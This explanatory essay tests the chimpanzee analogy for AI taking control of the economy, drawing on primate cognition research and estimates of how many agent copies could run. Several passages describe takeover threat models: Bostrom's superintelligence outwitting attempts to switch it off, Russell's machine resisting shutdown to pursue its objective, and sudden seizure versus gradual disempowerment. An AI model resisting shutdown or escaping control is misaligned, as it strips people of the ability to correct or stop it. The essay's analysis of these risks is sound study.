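# Losing control of an economy run by AI systems: the chimpanzee analogy and its limits

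## The argument that people may lose control, and its terms

In July 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, said that people will probably not be in control in ten years, and compared their position with that of chimpanzees. He was speaking to the editor Zanny Minton Beddoes in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). The comparison is familiar in debates about AI. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, for example when they clear a forest or leave it standing. If AI systems come to surpass people as people surpass chimpanzees, people may no longer decide what happens to people, especially in an economy where AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions.

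Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years, and he replied, "I think it is unlikely." He meant that humans were unlikely to be in control, although taken literally his reply denies the loss of control. The rest of his answer makes this plain, since he said that given a wide enough gap in intelligence, "it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge". He also seems to have misspoken when he compared the gap between AI and humans with the gap "between AI and chimpanzees", a wording that also appears in a second transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He presumably meant the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

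Reporters then reworded Musk's answer, and some misquoted it. IBTimes UK's *Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years* (2026) attributes the quotation "no longer be in charge of the world in 10 years" to Musk, but neither transcript has those words in his answer. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* uses almost the same words as a paraphrase, which is fair. cnyes' *馬斯克:AI浪潮無法阻擋* (2026) prints a supposed English original in which Musk talks of humans no longer being "the dominant force on the planet", but he says nothing like this in the exchange in either transcript. IBTimes UK also has Musk repeating an estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe. In the interview, Minton Beddoes brought up that figure as something Musk had said the year before, and Musk answered that the risk is "not zero".

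None of this shows that the forecast is true. Musk bases it on another forecast, that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. Alexey Lukatsky and Sergey Karelov, the two specialists consulted for RTVI's *А как быть с дефицитом ресурсов?*, both objected that nobody can measure such a sum. Lukatsky said, more cautiously, that by the early 2030s AI systems may well surpass almost any individual person across a very wide range of intellectual tasks. Musk also sells the technology, and The Economist's own article on the interview, which ran in Hindustan Times as *Elon Musk’s vision of the future*, remarks that his choice to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests".

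Still, Musk identified the economic side of the problem, which older versions of the comparison mostly lack. A year earlier, he had predicted that the idea of humans once managing an economy would come to seem quaint, as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*. He told The Economist that his shares let him control his companies' direction only until AI is smart enough to be in charge, after which controlling companies "won't really matter".

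Musk did not set out an argument in steps. With the missing pieces filled in, it has four premises:

1. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees because they outthink them.
2. AI systems will come to outthink people, and to outnumber them.
3. Competition will hand these systems most economic activity.
4. A party that others outthink and outnumber, and that nobody needs any longer, cannot keep control.

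From these it follows that people will lose control. Later sections test each premise.

The conclusion would follow from the other three premises even if the claim about chimpanzees were false. Chimpanzees are a single case, offered as evidence for the general rule that those who are outthought and unneeded cannot keep control. If humans got the better of chimpanzees through something other than outthinking them, the case supports the rule less well, but it does not refute it. The argument depends mostly on the rule itself. Someone could grant that AI systems will be cleverer, more numerous and busy in every trade, and still object that the owner of a firm often directs managers who are cleverer than she is and who outnumber her. A defender of the argument will reply that the owner is backed by courts and police, and that people staff both. Much of the dispute over the argument is about whether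 arrangements like hers could survive once people no longer staff the courts and police.

### Control, autonomy and alignment

"In control" and "in charge" cover several different powers. Control here means the power to direct a system, correct it and stop it. A homeowner directs a builder when she asks for a new kitchen, corrects him when she has him move the sink halfway through, and stops him when she sends him home.

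People can keep one of these powers and lose another. A train passenger chose where to go and can pull the emergency cord, but she cannot make the driver take another line. A patient under general anaesthetic chose the operation but can neither correct it nor stop it. The claim that humans will not be in control in ten years could therefore mean that people no longer set the ends AI systems pursue, that they set the ends but cannot change what the systems are doing, or that they cannot switch the systems off. Musk's remark about the direction of his companies concerns setting ends, but most of the older literature is about losing the ability to switch the systems off.

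A semi-autonomous AI system carries out long tasks and makes most of the choices itself, while people set the task and may step in. For example, a firm might tell such a system to find a cheaper supplier. The system chooses which suppliers to approach, compares their offers and drafts a contract, and a manager may check on it as it works. The manager directs the system, but whether she corrects it depends on how closely she reads what it produces. A firm that wants to save her time has a reason to let her read less.

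Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. Control is the ability to correct or stop the system. An aligned system would do what people want even if they had no control over it, but people can restrain a badly aligned system only while they keep control.

### How the comparison developed

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, made the comparison in 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In a newspaper letter titled "Darwin among the Machines", he described machines, half in jest, as a line of descent that was improving faster than any animal, and he predicted that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler thought this change was already advancing daily as people spent more of their lives tending machines. He also expected the machines to treat people well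 because they would need them, but later writers mostly dropped both points.

In 1951 Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped to found computer science, narrowed the worry from machines in general to machines that think. He said in a radio talk that such a machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that even if people could keep it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species. The off switch has been part of the discussion ever since. In another talk that year he went further, saying that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and he referred his listeners to Butler.

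The philosopher Nick Bostrom used gorillas instead of horses for the comparison. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves, and argued that human fate would come to depend in the same way on a superintelligence, a system far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. The change of animal matters because people feed horses that are useful to them, but hardly anybody needs a gorilla. An economy that no longer needs human workers would put people nearer to the gorilla's position than the horse's. A year later Bostrom used chimpanzees to answer people who count on switching such a system off. In a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, he asked why chimpanzees had never "flicked the off switch to humanity".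 He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent system would be much better at this.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named this worry the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains substantially more intelligent machines. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell argues that a machine pursuing a fixed objective will avoid being switched off, even if it has no desire to live, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off.

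In the same article, Russell used the chimpanzee to answer Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who had argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning it would also be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees. That is little comfort to chimpanzees, which "survive only because we deign to allow it".

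Russell's reply shows that a species can dominate another without being better at everything. It does not show which abilities make dominance possible, and AI Impacts list that gap among the objections to the argument. For example, a calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but does not dominate anyone. They add that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not obviously dominated them. Their remaining objection is that humans may control the fate of chimpanzees more because of shared culture and stored knowledge than because of individual brains.

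The phrase "second species argument" comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who developed the comparison into a chain of four claims in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. Ngo's first claim is that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The second is that these systems will be autonomous agents that pursue long-term, large-scale goals, because many kinds of training reward the pursuit of goals and some of those goals will widen in scope. The third is that these goals will by default conflict with what people want, because human desires are complex and the tools for shaping an AI system's goals are inadequate. The fourth is that such systems would gain control of humanity's future, though Ngo added that much would depend on how fast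 AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain their use, and how well people cooperate politically and economically.

He also said how confident he was in each claim, assuming the earlier ones were true. He was most confident that people will build such systems, and next most confident that autonomous, misaligned ones would gain control. He was less sure that their goals would conflict with human wishes, and least sure that they would have long-term, large-scale goals at all. He conceded that his reasoning about goals may have relied too much on comparing AI systems to people. Humans succeeded through both intelligence and what he called a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", and an intelligent AI system won't necessarily have that drive.

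Unlike the four premises above, Ngo's second species argument requires AI systems to have far-reaching goals that conflict with human ones. In the economic version, competition leads firms and governments to hand their decisions to AI systems, because rivals who do so get ahead, and those systems may have no goals at all. Doubting that AI systems will have conflicting goals is therefore an objection to Ngo's argument but not to the economic version. In 2020 Ngo gave little credence to slower, structural harms of this kind because hardly anyone had investigated them in depth.

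In *Gentleness and the artificial other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) reduces the argument to a single premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary". He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, a picture that gets people thinking. His one-line version is that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. The analogy is limited because people build AI systems and get to shape them first, which chimpanzees never did with humans.

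The admission does not necessarily defeat the argument. Ngo distinguishes how likely the second species argument is to be correct from how seriously people should take it. He borrows an illustration from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within a century. People should still prepare, even if they doubt the message or doubt that the aliens are hostile. This is a sound reason to examine the argument but not to believe its conclusion, and Ngo himself warns against extending this reasoning to risks with a probability much below 1%.

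### Losing control, being treated badly and dying out

Musk has used chimpanzees to illustrate displacement, subordination and being left alone, which shows how easily these different outcomes can be confused. Axios' *Elon Musk* reported an earlier interview in which he said that *Homo sapiens* had pushed the other primates into small habitats, so that few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain. That comparison is about bad treatment and, at the extreme, extinction. To The Economist he used chimpanzees only to make a point about who is in charge, and in the same conversation he predicted "amazing abundance" for everyone. In a podcast with the biographer Walter Isaacson released in October 2026, he suggested, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), that AI might take as little interest in controlling people as people usually take in the chimpanzees of a forest.

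Losing control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the systems that shape their lives. Being treated badly means that those systems, or whoever commands them, leave people poorer, less free or less safe than they could have been. Extinction means that no people are left. A pet dog shows that losing control does not necessarily lead to bad treatment or extinction. When Minton Beddoes reminded Musk that he had once said people would be pet Labradors at best, he answered, "Well, Labradors are pretty happy creatures." They often are, but a Labrador doesn't choose its owner or its food, and it can do nothing if the owner turns cruel. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes Musk describing the same dependence more bluntly to Isaacson: "So I hope the AI is nice to us."

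Terrible outcomes are also possible while some people remain in control throughout. A government with perfectly obedient AI systems could use them to oppress its citizens or to fight a war that nobody survives.

Writers do not always keep to these distinctions. AI Impacts' version goes in a single step from the arrival of a more capable "species" to the claim that humans will lose control over the future and that the future will lose most of its value. Loss of value and extinction each need a separate argument about what the systems would do with the control they had gained. If the four premises are true, they establish only the loss of control. That alone would be serious, because people who can neither correct nor stop a system have no remedy if it begins to treat them badly.

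People can also lose control quickly or slowly. In a sudden seizure of power, AI systems act against people's wishes and prevent them from intervening, so that someone tries to switch the systems off and can't. Bostrom's chimpanzee analogy, Russell's machine with a fixed objective and the takeover scenarios on which Ngo concentrated all concern this kind of loss. In a slow loss, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, people give up one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, and nobody ever defies them. The off switch may still work, but hospitals, payrolls and food deliveries have come to depend on the systems, so using it would do too much harm.

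## Why humans control the fate of chimpanzees

The argument's first premise is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Hardly anyone doubts that humans have this control, but it is much less certain that intelligence is the reason. The reason is what matters for AI, since AI systems may or may not come to share whatever advantage humans have.

### What humans decide for chimpanzees

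Fewer than 460,000 chimpanzees remain in Africa, where one to two million once lived, according to *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures*. There are about 8.3 billion people, or roughly 18,000 for every chimpanzee. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) classes chimpanzees as Endangered on its Red List of threatened species. In their 2016 assessment for that list, *Pan troglodytes*, Humle, Maisels and colleagues suspected that the population would fall by more than half between 1975 and 2050. The western subspecies is Critically Endangered. Its population fell by 80% between 1990 and 2014, to about 52,800, according to *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*.

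Much of what happens to chimpanzees depends on decisions in which they have no part. In roughly the 25 years before 2016, governments granted logging concessions over almost all the dry-land forest outside protected areas in the central chimpanzee's range. Hunters then used the loggers' roads to enter the forest, according to Humle and colleagues. About 42% of the African apes' range is also suitable for growing oil palms, so demand for palm oil may determine what happens to much of it.

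Other human decisions protect chimpanzees. Every country where they live wild bans killing, capturing or trading them, although poaching is still the greatest threat to most of them. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered wildlife, lists them in its strictest category. Its secretariat nevertheless reported in *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2023) that the overall status of great apes had not improved since 2018. The treaty's members agreed at a recent summit to revive a task force against ape trafficking, according to Mongabay's *Chimpanzees and gorillas among most traded African primates, report finds* (2026).

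Humans also decide which chimpanzees live in captivity and what happens to them there. ATTA (2026), a travel trade body, reported that an alliance of African sanctuaries had found 418 officially recorded transactions in chimpanzees, 138 of them in live animals, with Germany, the United States and Denmark as the leading importers. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health, which had paid for invasive experiments on chimpanzees for decades, decided to retire its last research chimpanzees, which had no influence over either the experiments or their retirement.

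Chimpanzees cannot direct, correct or stop what humans do. But humans barely direct wild chimpanzees either, which choose their own food, mates and quarrels. Nobody set out to reduce the number of chimpanzees, but it fell because loggers wanted timber and hunters wanted meat.

Some of the decline is outside human control. In Tanzania's Gombe National Park, where Jane Goodall began her observations in 1960, the population has fallen from about 150 to about 77. eTurboNews' *Tanzania's Iconic Gombe Chimpanzees Plunge Nearly 50 Percent Since Jane Goodall's Era* attributes more than half of the recorded deaths to disease and about a fifth to fights between chimpanzee communities. But farms and settlements also hem in the park, and the chimpanzees cannot move them. If people were ever in this position with AI systems, the systems might never give them orders, but would do a great many things without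 taking them into account.

### What small children can do that apes cannot

Humans may dominate other great apes because they have more general intelligence, as their brains are about three times as large, or because they have evolved special skills for learning from one another. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these explanations in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by comparing children with apes. If the first is right, children should beat apes by about the same margin on every kind of task. If the second is right, there should be an age at which children do about as well as apes on tasks involving objects but much better on social tasks.

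Researchers tested 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant worked alone with an experimenter on 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total over several days. In the physical tasks, they had to track hidden rewards, compare quantities, work out causes and use a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution, follow a gaze, interpret a hint and work out what somebody was trying to do.

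| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick as a tool | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Judging from a noise where the reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding what others see and intend | 65% | 40% | 36% |

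The widest gap was in learning from a demonstration. After watching someone solve a problem with no obvious solution, the children nearly always solved it themselves and the apes hardly ever did. But in the stick task, chimpanzees succeeded more than three times as often as children, though each participant had only one try.

The tie on the physical tasks does not show that humans and chimpanzees are equally intelligent. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), quoting *Science*, noted that the researchers picked an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. The informative result is that children who only matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks already did far better on the social ones.

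Herrmann and colleagues raised two doubts themselves. First, the children also did better than the apes on the causal tasks that did not involve handling a tool, such as inferring from a rattle where the food was. Perhaps humans are special in their grasp of unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Second, the apes had to deal with a tester of another species. The team did not think this explained the gap, because earlier studies had found no significant effect of human testers and the apes were bolder than the children in the test room.

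### How cumulative culture works

Learning from demonstration makes cumulative culture possible, meaning knowledge and technique that each generation learns from the last and adds to. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains substances that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. A cook who only boiled the roots would get rid of the bitter taste and feel well, but the remaining poison would harm her family over the years. She could hardly discover the mistake from her own experience.

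The procedure can develop one step at a time, without anyone inventing all of it. Somebody stumbles on a step that helps, perhaps without knowing why. Others copy her because her family is healthy or because they respect her, and their children learn the whole procedure, including steps that no one can explain. If somebody later improves a step, the improvement spreads in the same way. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares this to a ratchet, because accurate copying keeps the technique from slipping back and lets the next inventor start where the last one stopped.

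Copying needs to be accurate even when a step seems useless. In 2005 the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and small children how to get a reward out of a box, and included a step that did nothing. When the box was transparent, so that this was visible, the chimpanzees left the step out but the children still copied it. The chimpanzees' approach was more sensible for the box, but a cook who left out every step that seemed useless would skip many of the steps needed to prepare manioc.

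The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed much of the mathematics behind this account. They showed that imitation works best when learners are selective about whom they copy, for example by preferring successful people or following the majority. A population that imitates this way can develop techniques that none of its members understands.

Henrich's evidence includes explorers who starved or fell ill where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, the home of the Yandruwandha. They had eaten cakes that the Yandruwandha made from nardoo, a water fern, and they learned to gather and grind it themselves. They ate large amounts, grew weaker and died. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the two men had probably missed the steps that make it safe. Their companion John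 King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Sir John Franklin's expedition lost all 129 of its men after ice trapped their ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in 1846. Roald Amundsen fared much better when he wintered on the island half a century later, having learned how to dress and travel from the Inuit, who had long lived in the region. But Amundsen had only six men with him, and Franklin's crew may have been too large for the land to feed, regardless of what they knew. These cases are anecdotes, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a clever individual can work out how to live anywhere.

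### Why the number of people matters

A skill can also disappear. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit of north-west Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They went without for about forty years, until Inuit from the Baffin Island region arrived and taught them.

Henrich published a simple model of such losses in 2004. Suppose that N people all try to copy the most skilled person among them. They typically fall short by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Their results also vary, by an amount β, so that a few learners are lucky or gifted enough to surpass their teacher. From one generation to the next,

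change in average skill = β × (ln N + 0.577) − α

where ln is the natural logarithm. With more learners it is likelier that someone does exceptionally well, and the next generation copies that person. If α is five times β, skill improves in any group of more than about 83 people. If α is eight times β, the group needs about 1,670, and a smaller one slowly forgets.

The evidence for the model is mixed. Michelle Kline and Boyd found in 2010 that among ten island societies in Oceania, those with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complicated ones. But Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues argued in 2016 that neither archaeology nor the study of hunter-gatherers supports a general link between population size and technology. The claim that isolated groups can lose skills is better supported than any specific population size below which they would lose them.

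### How much of this chimpanzees have

Studies since 2024 have narrowed the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a device that released peanuts if they fetched a wooden ball, held open a drawer, dropped the ball in and shut the drawer. For three months, none solved it. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and within another three months 14 others had learned to use the device. So chimpanzees can learn from one another a skill they failed to invent, which many researchers had doubted. Alice Bridges and colleagues found the same ability in bumblebees that year, using a two-step puzzle box.

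Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024) compared the foraging techniques of chimpanzees at 35 sites with genetic traces of past migration between the sites. The most complicated techniques, which use several tools in sequence, tended to occur in populations that migrants had connected. This is consistent with chimpanzees adding to what they learn from neighbours. If they do, humans damage chimpanzee culture by breaking up forests. Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues (2019) had already reported that chimpanzees' learned behaviour varies less where people have intruded more.

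Chimpanzees also reason better than sceptics assumed. Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues (2025) gave them a clue that food was in one container and then a clue that it was in another. The chimpanzees kept their first choice when the new clue was weaker and switched when it was stronger. They also took account of signs that an earlier clue had been misleading.

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman (2024) conclude from findings of this kind that other animals also have cumulative culture, but that human culture is special because it is open-ended. Chimpanzee traditions soon reach a limit, while nobody has found a limit for human traditions.

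### Three explanations and what they mean for AI

Besides individual intelligence and cumulative culture, there is a third candidate, large-scale cooperation. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the case for it in *Sapiens*. Chimpanzees cooperate flexibly but only with animals they know, in communities that average 35 members and rarely exceed 150. Ants cooperate in far greater numbers but rigidly. Only humans work flexibly with millions of strangers, through things like money, law and religion. The explanations lead to different expectations about AI:

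| What gives humans their advantage | What to expect of AI |
|---|---|
| Individual intelligence: each human reasons better than each chimpanzee | One system that reasons far better than any person could gain the upper hand, even alone |
| Cumulative culture: humans learn from each other and build on it | A brilliant but isolated system would resemble a stranded explorer; the advantage goes to whoever gathers and passes on knowledge fastest |
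| Large-scale cooperation: humans act together in huge numbers | AI systems would need to coordinate reliably; systems that serve rival firms may not add up to one party |

Human power grew most in the last few thousand years, while human brains did not grow, which suggests that individual intelligence is not the whole explanation. Comments under the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quote the writer David Chapman, who goes further and says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. That is an exaggeration, since people with fire and spears had settled most of the world before anyone farmed.

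An individual human is more intelligent than an individual chimpanzee, though one commenter concludes that they are about equally intelligent. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki in their home as if she were a child, and after years of teaching she could say about four words. To take part in human culture, an animal needs the right kind of brain as well as life among people. Culture may have helped to produce that brain, since cooking let human ancestors manage with smaller guts and use the saved energy for thinking.

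The best-supported answer therefore combines all three. Humans have brains that let them learn unusually well from one another, and over many generations they have used that ability to build up techniques and institutions that no individual could have devised. The summary in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) includes part of this explanation, since it attributes human dominance to "superior cognitive and coordination abilities", but Musk's version treats a wide enough gap in intelligence as sufficient on its own.

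### If AI systems can copy what they learn

The cultural explanation seems to weaken the chimpanzee analogy, because it implies that a machine could be cleverer than any human without dominating anybody. Defenders of the analogy reply that AI systems are better placed than humans to accumulate knowledge. A human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, and much of what she knows is lost when she dies. A developer can copy a trained AI system, including everything it has learned, in minutes, and the copy will not age. Large language models have also been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. In Henrich's model, exact copying would reduce the shortfall α to zero, so even a small population would stop losing knowledge.

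This is a good reply, but it doesn't address where new knowledge comes from. Copying preserves a skill without improving it. In the model, improvement depends on β, the variation among learners. A thousand exact copies of one system have had the same training and will tend to share its blind spots, while a thousand people with different upbringings are more likely to include one who tries something odd that works. Giving the copies different tasks and information would restore some of the variety.

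AI systems do not automatically share what they learn. A typical language model's network does not change while it works, so other copies can use what one copy learns on a job only if somebody stores it where they can read it or trains it into the next version. Competing companies also have little reason to share this information with each other. Developers have strong incentives to remove the technical obstacles to sharing, so it would be unwise to rely on those obstacles for long.

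*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* raises a different doubt. AI systems may well accumulate knowledge better than people do, but people already accumulate a lot of it, whereas chimpanzees accumulate hardly any. The step from almost no cumulative culture to a great deal may matter more than a further increase. A commenter goes further, saying that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, so AI could only do it faster.

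The recent chimpanzee studies make such a sharp line hard to defend. If chimpanzees have a little cumulative culture and humans have much more, there could be levels above the human one. Speed alone might also be enough. Another commenter imagines being awake only one day a month while everyone else lives normally, and expects that he would be overwhelmed by what he had missed after a few such days.

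People have an advantage that chimpanzees lacked, because AI systems learned from human writing and still record much of their work in human languages. Under the cultural explanation, the analogy still holds, but it depends on how freely AI systems share what they learn with each other and with people, which reasoning tests do little to measure.

### Elephants, beetles and leopards

Grace and Young repeat the objection about elephants with beetles in place of moths. The comparison of chimpanzees with leopards in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* is a better test of whether intelligence brings dominance, because elephants and insects have little to fight over. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than leopards, yet leopards kill them. Elephants' intelligence has not protected them from humans, either. The number of African forest elephants has fallen by more than 60% in recent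 decades, mainly because of ivory poaching and habitat loss, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Wildlife Population Plunges By 80% in Five Decades, WWF Warns*.

The usual answer is that intelligence brings dominance only above a threshold. An animal slightly cleverer than a leopard gains little from the difference, but one that can make a bow and teach others to make it has a far greater advantage. In 1996, Boyd and Richerson suggested why such a threshold might exist and why species seldom cross it. They argued that the ability to learn complicated techniques from others has biological drawbacks and is useless to the first animals that have it, because there are no such techniques yet to learn.

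This answer keeps the premise defensible, but the analogy then rests on a single case, because only humans have crossed the threshold. We therefore cannot learn from other animals whether there is another threshold above humans, or whether being further past the same one would have a similar effect. The forum post describes this as "a genuinely open question", which seems right.

Conflicts between human societies are in one respect a closer analogy to conflict between humans and AI systems than human control of chimpanzees is, since both sides have cumulative culture. Grace and Young observe that powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually regained independence. Colonised peoples could learn to use their rulers' weapons, laws and printing presses, which chimpanzees cannot do. This history offers limited comfort, because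 colonisers destroyed some peoples and independence often took generations.

The more intelligent side may also lose when the contest is unlike chess. A comment under the forum post gives the example of chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, she can no longer swerve, and even a cleverer opponent must give way or crash. This tactic works only for someone who can seriously harm the other side. Chimpanzees cannot threaten humanity with such harm, and it is an open question whether people could still threaten AI systems with it.

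### Evolution was not selecting for technology

The comparison with chimpanzees also encourages people to expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Chimpanzees can crack nuts, while humans, whose brains are three times as large but otherwise built on much the same plan, can build power stations. Perhaps a moderate increase in computing power could likewise turn a useful AI system into one that nobody can restrain.

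Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed this inference in his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018). Evolution selected the ancestors of chimpanzees for surviving and breeding in forests, and hardly at all for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. They were poor at these things largely because there had been little pressure to be good at them, so a few simple changes could make an enormous difference. He argued that humans have a much smaller advantage on tasks for which evolution did select chimpanzees. AI developers, by contrast, constantly select for usefulness, so they should find the easy improvements early, and each system should be only somewhat better than the one before.

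How well this works depends on whether developers are selecting for the right ability. They train language models largely to predict text and then to succeed at tasks that can be scored. Neither is the same as building up knowledge with other systems over years. If humans got their power from building up knowledge together, developers could be neglecting that ability much as evolution did, and a simple change made late could still produce a jump in capability. The more developers train AI systems to work in groups and to keep and improve shared records, the less likely such a jump becomes.

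People could lose control even if Christiano is right that progress will be steady. Steady progress would give them more warning of a sudden seizure of power, but it would do less to prevent a gradual loss of control, in which each new system is a little better than the last and firms hand over a few more decisions to it.

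## How AI systems could outnumber and outthink people

The argument's second premise is that AI systems will come to outnumber and outthink people. The prediction about numbers is mostly a matter of arithmetic, since a developer can run as many copies of a trained system as its computers can support. Whether the copies would outthink people has to be measured, and the existing measurements differ by large factors.

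### How many copies could run at once

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes a certain number of arithmetic operations. So

copies running at once = usable computing power ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second)

This example uses round numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. It assumes that developers have 10^21 operations a second available for running a model, that the model needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, and that each copy writes 50 tokens a second. One copy then needs 10^13 operations a second, so 100 million copies can run at once. Each copy can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time worker does about 40, so together the copies supply as many hours as 420 million full-time workers. The world's labour force is about 3.7 billion people, nearly nine times as many.

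Any of these inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten:

| Change to the round assumptions | Copies running at once | Workers whose hours they supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 420 million |
| Ten times the computing power | 1 billion | 4.2 billion |
| Ten times the operations per token | 10 million | 42 million |
| Ten times the tokens per second | 10 million | 42 million |

The last row is misleading because copies that write ten times as fast also get ten times as much done in an hour. The total amount of text depends only on the computing power and the operations per token, so whether we call it the output of 100 million copies or of 10 million faster ones is partly a choice about how to count.

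Published estimates lead to similar numbers. In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, a chip made by Nvidia. One H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so the total is about 1.5 × 10^22. Much of that goes to training new models, and a chip that is generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so this calculation assumes that only a tenth is usable. A model needs roughly two operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number in its network) that it uses. The leading American developers keep that number of parameters secret, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed that its V3 model of December 2024 uses 37 billion per token, which requires about 7.4 × 10^10 operations. At 50 tokens a second, the usable computing power could run about 400 million copies,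 which would work as many hours as 1.7 billion people. If a model needed ten times as many operations per token, there would be 40 million copies, equivalent to 170 million workers.

Today's chips probably could not supply as many hours of work as the world's workers do, but they are within a factor of about twenty. Epoch AI estimated that the chips' total computing power was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow twentyfold in about two and a half years.

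Chips limit how many copies of an AI system could run, but the number that do run depends on how many are worth their price. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks) a day in October, at the prices it charges customers. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives the corresponding amount of work as 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. If both figures describe the same typical researcher, an agent costs about $53 an hour. Running 100 million of them day and night would then cost about $46 trillion a year, well over a third of the world's annual output. The actual cost could be lower, because list prices include a profit and will presumably fall, and researchers at OpenAI have reason to use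 the most expensive settings.

### Agents already at work

AI agents already outnumber people inside the companies that build them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform, which is far more than it has employees. If that many ran day and night, they would work as many hours as about 126,000 people with 40-hour weeks.

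At OpenAI, two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at their busiest, and more than 10% ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents did 5.7 workdays of work per researcher, up from about half a workday in May. These researchers are the heaviest users in the world and don't pay for the agents themselves, so their figures shouldn't be extrapolated to office workers worldwide, but they show how quickly the number of agents can rise once people find them useful.

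### Why a copy is not a worker

A worker-equivalent is the amount of AI work that replaces one full-time human worker. A copy of an AI system that runs for 40 hours may provide much less than one worker-equivalent, mainly because agents often fail. OpenAI estimated that in March 2026 its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 46% by October.

Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours. She gives it to an agent, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent has failed. She saves an average of about 11 minutes per task if the agent succeeds 23% of the time, and about 53 minutes if it succeeds 46% of the time. The agent doesn't replace her in either case, even if it runs constantly. But doubling its success rate saves her almost five times as much time, so the number of worker-equivalents can rise much faster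 than the number of copies.

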